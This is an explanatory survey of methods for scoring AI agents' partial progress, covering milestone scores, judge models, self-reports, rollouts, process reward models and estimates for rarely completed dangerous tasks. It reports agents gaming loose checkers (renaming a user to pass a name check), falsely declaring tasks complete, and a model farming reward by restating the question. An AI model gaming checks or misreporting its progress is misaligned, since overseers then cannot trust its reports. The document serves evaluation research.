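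An agent can also collect points without getting closer to the goal. *OSWorld 2.0* describes the task of finding the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the places along the way would also give credit for a driving route. One agent tested by Xu and colleagues could not find the coworker it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that coworker's name. A checker that verified only the recipient's name would have accepted a message to the renamed user.

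*OSWorld 2.0* looks for such loopholes in three stages. A coding agent first writes tests for the scoring rules, then two people complete the task independently, and finally several frontier agents attempt it. The agents' runs often contain solutions the task's author did not expect. The paper also looks for the opposite fault, where a rigid check rejects a correct solution over a harmless difference in formatting. This takes a lot of work. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours creating the tasks for Xu and colleagues.

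### Turning milestones into a score

In a hypothetical ten-action run of the train task, the agent has found the timetable, listed the trains and identified the cheapest one by its fourth action. It then submits the same payment form six times, and the payment fails each time. Its success score is 0 and its progress rate is 3/4 = 0.75.

Ma and colleagues define the progress rate at step t as the best match so far between the state of the environment and the goal. For a task with K subgoals g₁ to g_K,

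r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ_k f(s_i, g_k),

where f(s_i, g_k) is 1 if the state at step i matches subgoal k and 0 otherwise. In one household task, the agent has to put a clean egg in the microwave. The subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave, so opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. Some goals allow a more gradual comparison. For a spreadsheet, f measures how similar the current table is to the finished one. Because the formula keeps the maximum, the progress rate can never fall.

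*AgentQuest* (Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) instead scores the current state, so progress can fall in some tasks. In Mastermind, one of its tasks, the agent has to guess a four-digit code. If the code is 5618, the guess 2318 has two digits in the right place and a progress rate of 0.5. If the agent then guesses 5234, its progress falls to 0.25, whereas a score based on the best match so far would stay at 0.5.

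They also measure how often an agent repeats itself:

RR_t = (t − |A_t|) / (T − 1).

Here |A_t| is the number of distinct actions up to step t, and T is the total number of steps. A similarity threshold determines when two actions count as the same. The failed train run has five distinct actions out of ten, so its repetition rate is (10 − 5)/(10 − 1) = 0.56.

Progress and repetition together can suggest what to fix. In Mastermind, an agent based on GPT-4 made progress for about 22 steps, then stalled at around 55% and began repeating old guesses. When Gioacchini and colleagues changed the agent to stop it repeating guesses, its success rate rose from 0.47 to 0.60. That is only two more wins in 15 games, so it could be due to chance. In a set of riddles, the same agent had a repetition rate of 0.81, but it made progress partly by asking slight variations on earlier questions. A high repetition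 rate is therefore a reason to read the transcript, but it isn't an error in itself.

A related measure counts the steps an agent takes after reaching its last new subgoal. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calls these redundancy steps and sets the count to 0 for successful runs. The failed train run has six redundancy steps. On household tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 13.8 redundancy steps per run, and its runs averaged 33.4 steps in total.

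Lu and colleagues studied whether agents could stop earlier without losing much progress. They measured the loss as the progress rate without early stopping minus the progress rate with it, and counted any gain as 0. This makes early stopping look worse than it is, because gains in some runs cannot cancel losses in others. With one stopping method, the average progress of Llama 3.1 70B on household tasks rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, but the measured loss was still 5.8 points.

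Xu and colleagues reserve half of the score for finishing the task:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full,

where S_full is 1 if the run passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In their own example, an agent earns 4 of 8 points on a project-management task and scores 0.25. The failed train run scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and a successful payment would have raised this to 1. The formula also ranks agents A and B in the more sensible order, since A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.45. There is nothing special about one half, however. A larger completion bonus brings the score closer to the success rate and leaves less room to distinguish between failed runs.

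| Measure | Failed train run |
|---|---|
| Success | 0 |
| Progress rate | 0.75 |
| Score with the completion bonus | 0.375 |
| Repetition rate | 0.56 |
| Redundancy steps | 6 |

All of these measures describe a single run. Developers often also want to know the best an agent can do in several attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, add a version for partial progress:

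MaxProgressRate@k = average over tasks of the highest progress rate in k attempts.

In the 300 train runs described earlier, the success rate was 40% and the average progress rate was 59%. For three independent attempts at these rates, pass@3 is 1 − 0.6³ = 78% and MaxProgressRate@3 is 90%. These higher figures are appropriate if someone can pick the best of the three attempts, but the 40% success rate is the relevant figure for a traveller who lets the agent try once.

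Chong and colleagues also measure how quickly an agent makes progress in a conversation with a user. Suppose two train agents each reach their third milestone on turn 6, but the first reached the other two on turns 1 and 2 and the second on turns 4 and 5. Progress per turn is 0.75/6 = 0.125 for both. The area under the progress curve is 2.63 for the first agent and 1.13 for the second, so this measure rewards early progress. That makes sense if early results help with later steps, but not if the agent can do the parts of the task in any order. It also assumes that agents cannot undo milestones.

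### What partial scores add to the success rate

A progress rate should at least agree with human judgments of progress. Ma and colleagues had four raters judge 60 runs for each of eight tasks, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between the raters' average and the automatic progress rate was above 0.95 on every task. However, the raters were among the paper's authors, so they may have shared the view of progress behind the formula.

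Partial scores are most useful when nearly every run fails. Ma and colleagues tested models that are now outdated. Llama2-13b succeeded in 2.1% of tasks and Mistral-7b in 3.9%, but their progress rates were further apart, at 18.9% and 24.6%. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). On tasks with tools, the larger model often failed to issue the final "finish" command, so its low success rate was partly due to a fault that is probably easier to fix than a lack of planning ability.

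The hacking puzzles of Al-Kaswan and colleagues are an even clearer case. In preliminary tests, no agent completely solved any of the ten puzzles, so pass/fail scoring would have given every agent 0. In the main experiment, ten models attempted each puzzle three times. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the milestones on average, the next four models reached between 20% and 22%, and the weakest reached 5%. The best model's lead looks real, because its uncertainty range of 29% to 44% doesn't overlap with any other model's. The order of the next four could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

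An agent that reached 35% of the milestones was not necessarily 35% of the way to a successful attack, because many agents did well at the start, when they scanned the target and looked for weak points, and failed at the later stages. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps. Some gained access as an ordinary user and then searched for the flag without first getting administrator rights.

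When a benchmark publishes both full and partial scores, readers can work out how far the agent got on the tasks it did not finish. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tested agents on part of OSWorld 2.0, calculates the partial score as the average score over all tasks. Since every finished task scores 100%, the average on the unfinished tasks is

(partial − full) / (100 − full) × 100.

The table applies this to the results for Claude Opus 4.8 in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, and Alibaba's Qwen-CUA-Max in *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

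| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | 60% |

Claude Opus 5 finished about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.8 and also got further on the tasks it didn't finish. The improvement on unfinished tasks may be larger than it looks, because the tasks Claude Opus 5 left unfinished are probably harder on average. Qwen-CUA-Max scores 0.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on full completion but slightly lower on the partial score. The 0.6-point gap is less than one task in 108, and the test setups may have differed, so neither score shows which model is better.

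The same calculation works for scores with a completion bonus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Xu and colleagues tested, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. It therefore earned about 48% of all points, and about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed. Mistaking the 39.3% for a plain progress rate would underestimate how far the agent got.

### How reliable judge models are

Programs cannot check every milestone. Some require judgement, such as whether an email suits the occasion, so evaluators often use a language model to decide. *MyPCBench* (2026) calls its judge model once for each rubric item and gives it the agent's full list of actions and every screenshot.

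Peng and colleagues tested 18 judge models on 2,458 such decisions, each with a human label. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on cases where the run met the requirement and its accuracy on cases where the run did not. Random guessing scores 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the material | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
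| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as individual people, and both did worse on the long coding runs. Other judges were much less reliable on some kinds of requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% on coding runs overall but only 72.1% on questions about the agent's use of tools, which can require checking every tool call in the run. In one case, an agent with a secret rule against revealing passwords correctly refused to reveal one but mentioned the rule in its refusal. The rubric asked whether the agent had kept its instructions secret, and the judge wrongly answered yes because the agent had refused.

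Small error rates add up over a rubric. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both reached and missed milestones, and its mistakes are independent. A train run that reached all four milestones scores 90% progress on average, but the judge marks it as a complete success only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. With 27 milestones, this falls to 6%. A run that reached no milestones scores 10% progress on average. Judge errors therefore pull average progress scores towards 50% and make full completion look rarer than it is.

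Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, the two groups of labellers for Peng and colleagues' data agreed on 90.4% of items. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.904 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.81.

*ClawTrack* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 between Claude Opus 4.8 and human experts who scored single turns of agent runs, compared with 0.87 among the experts. The sample was only 50 turns, with four scores each. Al-Kaswan and colleagues got much more variable results because they had one model summarise each run before another judged it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, kappa was 0.72 when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the summaries, 0.38 when GPT 4.1 Nano did and −0.26 when Grok 4.1 Fast did. All four judges had a negative kappa with Grok's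 summaries. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that weak summaries lose or distort evidence before the judge sees it, so evaluators should test the whole grading process, not just the judge.

Correlation is a weaker test of agreement than kappa. In *iOSWorld*, the judge's rubric scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human graders' scores. But a judge that scored every run exactly ten points too high would correlate perfectly with the human graders, so it would rank agents correctly while overstating how far each one got.

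Judges seem to score too generously. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared a judge with three psychologists on 1,080 rubric items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The judge and the psychologists agreed exactly on 91.8% of the items, and in the most common disagreement the judge gave 2 points where the psychologists gave 1. One reason is that a careless judge may accept an agent's claim to have finished the task. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that over-crediting matters more than overall agreement in deciding whether a judge is safe to use. To reduce it, the paper keeps the judge model fixed and revises the rubric's wording against runs whose real outcomes are known.

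*Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a similar process for coding agents. The developers first refined the rubric until human graders agreed with each other, then gave it to the judge. The judge's scores still did not match the human scores well enough, so they rewrote its scoring instructions over several rounds while leaving the human scores unchanged. The judge eventually reached human-level agreement on several of the rubric's dimensions, but not all. A judge tuned this way should be tested on new runs, because its instructions may fit the old ones too closely.

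The simplest protection is to use judges sparingly. In *OSWorld 2.0*, judge models decide 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task. They answer only yes-or-no questions, and the developers test each question on correct results and on wrong results that look similar.

### Whether agents can report their own progress

Asking the agent how far it has got would take much less work than checking milestones. Many agent programs already rely partly on such reports, because they stop when the model says it is done. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tests whether these reports are accurate.

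The researchers mainly used the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. That state is the same for the first two stages, so they accepted either tag before the agent's first change.

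Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks almost always left out the tag. The accuracy of the other seven depended strongly on the stage of the task.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

Among the five models that did worst in the middle of the task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage that the agent had already left. Most of the other wrong tags marked the task as completed too early. GPT-6 Astra had no trouble mid-task but often reported finished tasks as unfinished, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. This may be partly a disagreement about what "completed" means, since some tasks end when the agent transfers the customer to a human, and a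 model may not label the customer's problem "completed" at that point.

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not penalize a formatting error. Both models placed the tag inside a block of structured data, which the original grading program rejected. Under that strict rule, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 0% at every stage. An agent can therefore identify its stage correctly but report it in a form that another program can't use.

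Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted scenarios in which they could request a report at any stage. Most models again did better once the task was complete. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, reported correctly 97.9% of the time at the end but only 2.9% of the time after the first completed step. The main problem was different in these scenarios, because models often left out the report or made another tool call instead.

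The tags distinguish only four stages, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could correctly report that it has reached three of four milestones. But even errors at this coarse level matter in practice. In one telecom task, the customer needed a connection of at least 200 Mbps. The agent measured 27.5 Mbps but declared the task done, so the program stopped the run. Checking the measured speed against the requirement would have kept the run going.

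## Scoring an action by how much it changes the chance of success

Milestones show how far a run got, but some useful actions, such as sorting the listed trains by price, reach no milestone. To measure what an action contributes, evaluators have to estimate the agent's chance of success before and after it.

### Rollouts

A rollout is a fresh continuation from a saved state. The evaluator saves the state before an action and the state after it, lets the agent continue many times from each, and subtracts:

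estimated advantage = success rate from the state after − success rate from the state before.

If 160 of 400 rollouts succeed from the start of the train task, and 200 of 400 succeed once the agent has found the timetable, then finding the timetable scores 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10. The table shows these scores for a whole run, in which the agent identifies the cheapest train but then fails to pay.

| What the agent does | Value before | Value after | Change |
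|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the timetable | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Lists the trains | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Identifies the cheapest | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Fails to pay | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Whole run | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |

The changes always sum to the outcome minus the starting chance, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. They therefore sum to −0.40 in every failed train run and to +0.60 in every successful one. Failed runs can still be told apart by their individual changes. A run that never finds the timetable loses the whole 0.40 at once, while this run gained 0.40 over three good steps and then lost 0.80.

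A change in value reflects luck as well as the agent's contribution. Suppose the agent always fills in the payment form correctly, but the bank's server rejects one payment in five. When a payment is rejected, the value falls from 0.80 to 0, although the agent did nothing wrong. To separate luck from the agent's contribution, the evaluator can restore the state before the payment, repeat the same action many times and average the results. The average, Q(s, a), is 0.80, the same as the value before the payment, so the action's advantage is 0.

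The main drawback of rollouts is their number. To tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart with a 5% two-sided test and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists), an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

rollouts per state. For 0.40 and 0.50 this is 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385. Smaller differences need many more.

| Action | Values | Rollouts per state |
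|---|---|---|
| Sorting the trains by price | 0.60 and 0.66 | about 1,010 |
| Finding the timetable | 0.40 and 0.50 | about 385 |
| Identifying the cheapest train | 0.60 and 0.80 | about 80 |

Evaluators can reuse some of these rollouts, since the state after one action is also the state before the next. Even so, scoring all four actions of the failed run takes 1,540 rollouts, at 385 per state. For tasks that take hours, evaluators can usually do this only for a few actions they already suspect are important.

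*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an estimated pass rate alone doesn't show how precise the estimate is. Four successes in ten rollouts and 400 in 1,000 both give 0.40, but the margin of error is about 0.30 with ten rollouts and 0.03 with 1,000. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of rollouts with every estimate.

Rollouts also require a state that the evaluator can restore. Databases and virtual machines are easy to restore, but an evaluator can't take back an email sent to a real person. A rollout is misleading if the restored copy differs from the original in some way that matters, such as an expired login.

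### Advantages, state values and the policy that continues the run

Rollouts are easiest in mathematics, where the state is just the problem and the text written so far. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied how to turn rollouts into scores that help a language model find and learn correct solutions in *Rewarding Progress*. Earlier automated methods scored each step by Q(s, a), the success rate after the step. Setlur and colleagues argue for using the advantage instead.

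The score Q(s, a) equals V(s) + A(s, a), where V is the chance of success before the step and A, the advantage, is how much the step changes it. Q therefore mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the position the agent was already in. Suppose an agent searching for trains already has its list and wastes a search, which lowers its chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55. Another agent finds the timetable and raises its chance from 0.40 to 0.50. Scoring by Q ranks the wasted search higher (0.55 against 0.50), even though its advantage is −0.05 and the other step's is +0.10.

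This can mislead a search that has room for only a few partial solutions. In an example from the paper, the search can keep two. Ranking by Q retains a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops the state from which another step would have raised it by 0.20. Setlur and colleagues don't discard Q entirely, because a search also has to finish what is already going well. They score a step by

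Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a),

where π is the model they want to improve, μ is the policy that continues the run to determine the advantage, and α sets the weight of the advantage. They call μ the prover.

The choice of prover matters because a state's value depends on which policy continues from it. A very weak prover fails from nearly every state, and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every state, even after a useless step, so in both cases the advantages are close to 0. Using π itself as the prover adds nothing in training, because the standard learning algorithm already uses the model's own advantages.

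One way to get a stronger prover is to let the model try K times and keep the best attempt. If a single continuation succeeds with probability p, and a correct answer is always selected when there is one, the best of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the size of the same two improvements when measured with different provers.

| Prover | Step that raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 | Step that raises p from 0.40 to 0.50 |
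|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Best of 4 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Best of 32 | +0.16 | 0.00 |

Extra attempts make a good step easier to detect when the model rarely succeeds, but harder to detect when it already succeeds fairly often. Setlur and colleagues proved a more general version of this for an idealised learning rule. A prover helps more if its advantages differ strongly between the model's possible steps, and less if it ranks those steps very differently from how the model's own success rates rank them.

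The experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition problems from the MATH dataset. When the scores guided a search, accuracy was more than 8% higher than when a model generated complete solutions and a scorer picked the best one. The abstract reports a 1.5- to 5-fold saving in computation, but the results section reports a 5-fold saving for the largest model and a 10-fold saving for the two smaller ones, so the size of the saving is unclear. Training with the scores reached the same accuracy as training with rewards for the final answer alone, but used five to six times fewer samples.

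The experiments also agreed with the theory about provers. For the smallest model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the largest model, the weaker 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the largest model itself. The experiments used small models from 2024 on mathematics and were meant to improve a model rather than evaluate one, so the best prover may well be different for agents that use tools.

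Evaluators care which policy continues the run for a different reason. Rollouts by the agent under test measure how much an action helped that agent, while rollouts by a stronger agent measure how much it would have helped an agent able to make full use of it. If a stronger agent finds the right train 97% of the time without a list and 98% of the time with one, listing the trains raises its chance of success by only 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the agent in the running example. An irreversible mistake, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong train with the traveller's last money, ruins the task for both agents. Comparing the two sets of rollouts can therefore help distinguish between mistakes a stronger agent could recover from and mistakes no agent could repair.

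### Why an agent cannot earn progress by going in circles

Setlur and colleagues trained a model on Q-values from a strong prover, and it learned to produce nothing but rephrasings of the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after the model restates it, so every restatement got a high score. Its advantage, which measures how much a step changes the prover's chance of success, would have been about 0.

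Any score that rewards intermediate results risks encouraging an agent to repeat them instead of finishing the task. Suppose an agent that books train tickets gets 0.25 points each time it opens the list of trains and 1 point for booking the ticket. It can get 2.5 points by closing and reopening the list ten times.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ as

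F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ determines how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, with γ = 1 for no discount. If the potential is the progress rate and γ = 1, opening the list earns 0.25 and closing it costs 0.25. More generally, an agent that moves from s₀ through other states and back to s₀ earns

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s_n)] = 0.

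Over a complete run, the same cancellation leaves only the final potential minus the initial one. If every final state has a potential of 0, the extra rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. This also holds with a discount, as long as the rewards carry the same discount. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best. If the final potential were not set to 0, an agent that could end a run with a progress rate of 0.75 and keep the points might prefer a safe partial result to a risky attempt at the whole task.

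Rollout values fit this scheme exactly. If Φ(s) = V(s) before the end and 0 at the end, and γ = 1, the rewards in the failed train run are +0.10, +0.10, +0.20 and −0.80. A successful run has the same first three rewards, then 1 − 0.80 = +0.20. These rewards equal the changes in value in the first table.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any added reward not derived from a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The paper traces some well-known faults in older reward schemes to bonuses that did not come from a potential. It also describes how to build potentials from subgoals or from the distance to the goal.

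The guarantee holds even for a bad potential, but a bad potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial estimate of each state's value. The potential is therefore a hint about where to look first. An evaluator's score can also be impossible to farm and still be wrong about individual actions. If the potential overrates a web page, the agent gets too much credit for opening it and too much blame for leaving it.

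### Learned step scorers

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so researchers often run them once on a large set of examples and train a model to predict the results. The trained model can then score a new step without any rollouts. It is called a process reward model because it scores the steps of a process as well as its result. Other process reward models learn from human labels for each step.

A scorer is calibrated if its scores match actual success rates, so that about 70% of continuations succeed from states it scores at 0.7. Calibration is a stricter requirement than correct ranking. A scorer that gives 0.8 and 0.9 to states with true values of 0.3 and 0.6 ranks them correctly, but the advantage it implies for an action that moves from the first state to the second is +0.1 instead of +0.3.

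The difficulty comes partly from imprecise training data. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of visual reasoning problems that records how many of 16 continuations from each partial solution succeeded. A success rate estimated from 16 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.125. With 16 continuations per state, the step in the train task that raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.50 would appear to leave it unchanged or lower it about a third of the time.

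Standard training treats the observed rate as the truth. Li and colleagues instead train their scorer, BetaPRM, to predict two numbers: a success probability m and a concentration κ, which expresses how reliable the prediction is. Together they define a probability distribution over the true success rate, with standard deviation

σ = √(m(1 − m)/(κ + 1)).

A prediction of 0.60 has a standard deviation of 0.22 when κ = 4 and 0.07 when κ = 50. Training rewards the scorer for giving a high probability to the observed number of successes and penalises high concentration when the prediction differs from the observed rate.

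The researchers used BetaPRM to choose among 16 candidate solutions, with a penalty for solutions that contained many uncertain steps. Across four versions of BetaPRM, each built on a different model, the chosen answers were on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those a standard scorer chose. BetaPRM was not clearly better at identifying wrong steps (both kinds of scorer had F1 scores of about 61 to 63 out of 100), so the benefit probably came from recognising which scores to distrust. These results are indirect evidence of calibration, because they measure the accuracy of the selected answers. A direct test would group steps with similar scores and compare those scores with the results of fresh rollouts.

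Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty to decide where to use more computation. Their program stopped when one solution was reliably ahead and otherwise generated new continuations from uncertain points. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions and was more accurate on all four benchmarks. Evaluators could similarly accept the scorer's confident predictions and run real rollouts only for the uncertain ones.

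Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid most rollouts even when labelling the training data. They measure how much a step changes the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, compared with several wrong answers. Suppose a step raises the correct answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowers that of a wrong answer from 0.30 to 0.15. The score is

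ln(0.40/0.20) − ln(0.15/0.30) = 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39.

Labelling with this method took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than labelling with eight rollouts per step. On PRMBench, a test of step scorers, a scorer trained on the new labels scored 58.8. A scorer trained on rollout labels scored 38.8, and one trained on labels with an added advantage term in the style of Setlur and colleagues scored 49.6. The new method's scores were noisy for early steps, when the model was still far from an answer, so the researchers also tried a version that keeps rollouts for the first step. A scorer trained on those labels scored 60.7, and labelling still took 70% less time.

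Lee and colleagues converted the raw scores, which ranged from about −3 to 3, to labels from 0 to 1 by comparing the scores with one another. A label of 0.7 therefore does not mean that the model has a 70% chance of solving the problem after that step. The method also needs a correct answer that a model can assign a probability to. Mathematics problems have one, but the goal of the train task is a reservation in a database, which has no equivalent short answer.

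Learned scorers can also fail to account for what has already happened. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that estimate progress from videos of robots. It used 24 tasks in which the current image is not enough to judge progress, such as pressing the same button eight times. The average error was between 15.6 and 31.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One model gave nearly the same estimate for all eight button presses. In another task, in which a robot inserted three tubes, its estimate reached 78% when only one was in place. Models with access to the full history also made such mistakes.

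When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the current subtask and the relevant facts from earlier, the errors fell to between 3.4 and 6.7 points. Some of this improvement was built into the test, because the researchers also started each estimate at the true starting point of its subtask. When each model had to continue from its own previous estimate, the errors were between 4.7 and 17.1 points, and one model barely improved. These models estimate progress, not the chance of success, and they watch robots rather than read transcripts. But a scorer for language-model agents has the same difficulty when two moments look alike, such as the first and fifth attempts to submit a payment form. Evaluators should test it on such pairs before trusting its scores.

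### Tasks that no run completes

If every rollout fails from every state, every estimated value and advantage is 0. This happens in practice. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on long, repetitive computer tasks and reports a success rate of 0.00% for five of its eight agents. People completed 82.62% of the tasks, so the tasks were possible.

If a model fails all 100 of its test runs, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. That may be too high if the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network. If the true rate is one in 10,000, directly observing even one success would take about 10,000 runs on average.

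In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for such cases. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using tasks where they could also measure the true success rate.

The **milestone method** starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, as if it had already completed the previous ones. The evaluator measures how often it reaches the next milestone and multiplies the rates:

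P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_n | M_{n−1}).

For the train task, this gives 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.40, the true success rate. The prepared states can come from a human-written solution or from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestones.

The benefit is greatest when success is rare. A longer post by the same researchers, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, considers a task with two milestones, each of which the agent reaches one time in 20. The chance of completing both is 1/400, or 0.25%. In 100 complete runs, the agent would fail at the first milestone about 95 times, so the evaluator would learn little about the second. The chance that no run would succeed is 78%. Testing each milestone 100 times takes about as much effort, because each attempt covers only part of the task, and it reduces the variance of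 the estimate by a factor of about 9.5. The standard error falls from 0.50 to about 0.16 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the agent can complete the task only by reaching the milestones in order. To test what happens when this assumption doesn't hold, Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks, most from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before. GPT-4o attempted most of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted some of the easier ones, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone.

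The researchers first counted a complete run as successful only if the agent had submitted the right result for every milestone in the right order. Under this rule, the true success rate was inside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. They then counted every run with a correct final answer as successful, which is what a user would normally care about. Under this second rule, the true rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it.

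The agents had found solutions that the milestones didn't cover. In one problem, the agent was expected to calculate in kilometres per hour but used marathons per hour. In another task, a step had 12 possible results, so an agent that failed the earlier steps could still guess the right one. In some cases the agent solved a milestone but forgot to submit the result. All of these runs could succeed, but the estimate left them out.

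The prepared states also caused errors. In the one task that failed even under the strict rule, only seven of 100 attempts reached the first milestone, and all seven solutions were poor. The agent did badly when it continued from them, so the estimate was too low. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%, although the true rate was 1%. A prepared state can thus be better or worse than the states the agent normally reaches, just as a different prover changes the value of a state.

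The method works best when there is only one plausible route. For example, one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks requires the agent to download software, create a Bitcoin wallet and then generate an address. The method works badly for tasks such as fixing several unrelated bugs, where any fixed order excludes most solutions. For dangerous tasks, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it can make an agent look safer than it is.

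**Expert best-of-N** doesn't need milestones. At each step, the evaluator samples N actions from the model and sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the action at position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so actions further down the list count as more help. This amounts to multiplying the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

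| Expert picks | Bits of help | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1st action | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2nd action | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3rd action | 3.6 | 1/12 |

These factors sum to 1 over all positions, so they form a valid probability distribution. But they don't depend on how often the agent would have chosen a useful action by itself. Even if the first action on the list is right and the agent always chooses it, the estimate falls by half. A perfect agent that needs ten actions would have an estimated success rate of 1/1,024.

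The correct factor would compare how likely the agent is to take an action alone with how likely it is to take that action with the expert's selection. For a step where almost any action works, this factor should be close to 1. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were consistently too low and correlated weakly with the true success rates. The result also depends on the expert, and checking several actions at every step takes a lot of human work.

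Expert best-of-N can still be useful for finding out whether an agent is capable of a rare behaviour at all and where it needs help, but its numbers are not reliable estimates of the chance of success. For better estimates, Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting methods that physicists and engineers use to simulate rare events.

### What a record without successes supports

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use the term "clean sheet" for a record in which an agent fails every attempt at every milestone, and they calculate how much reassurance such a record offers. They use a result from Phuong and colleagues, who tested two versions of Gemini 1.0 on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten runs from the start of each milestone. Phuong and colleagues concluded that a complete attempt at the task would have less than a 1 in 2,700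 chance of success.

But an agent in use may try many times, and its overall chance of success then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. An agent that has to start over after each failure must pass all four milestones in a row, while one that keeps its progress only has to pass each milestone once. For example, a hacking agent that has obtained a working password still has it after its next step fails.

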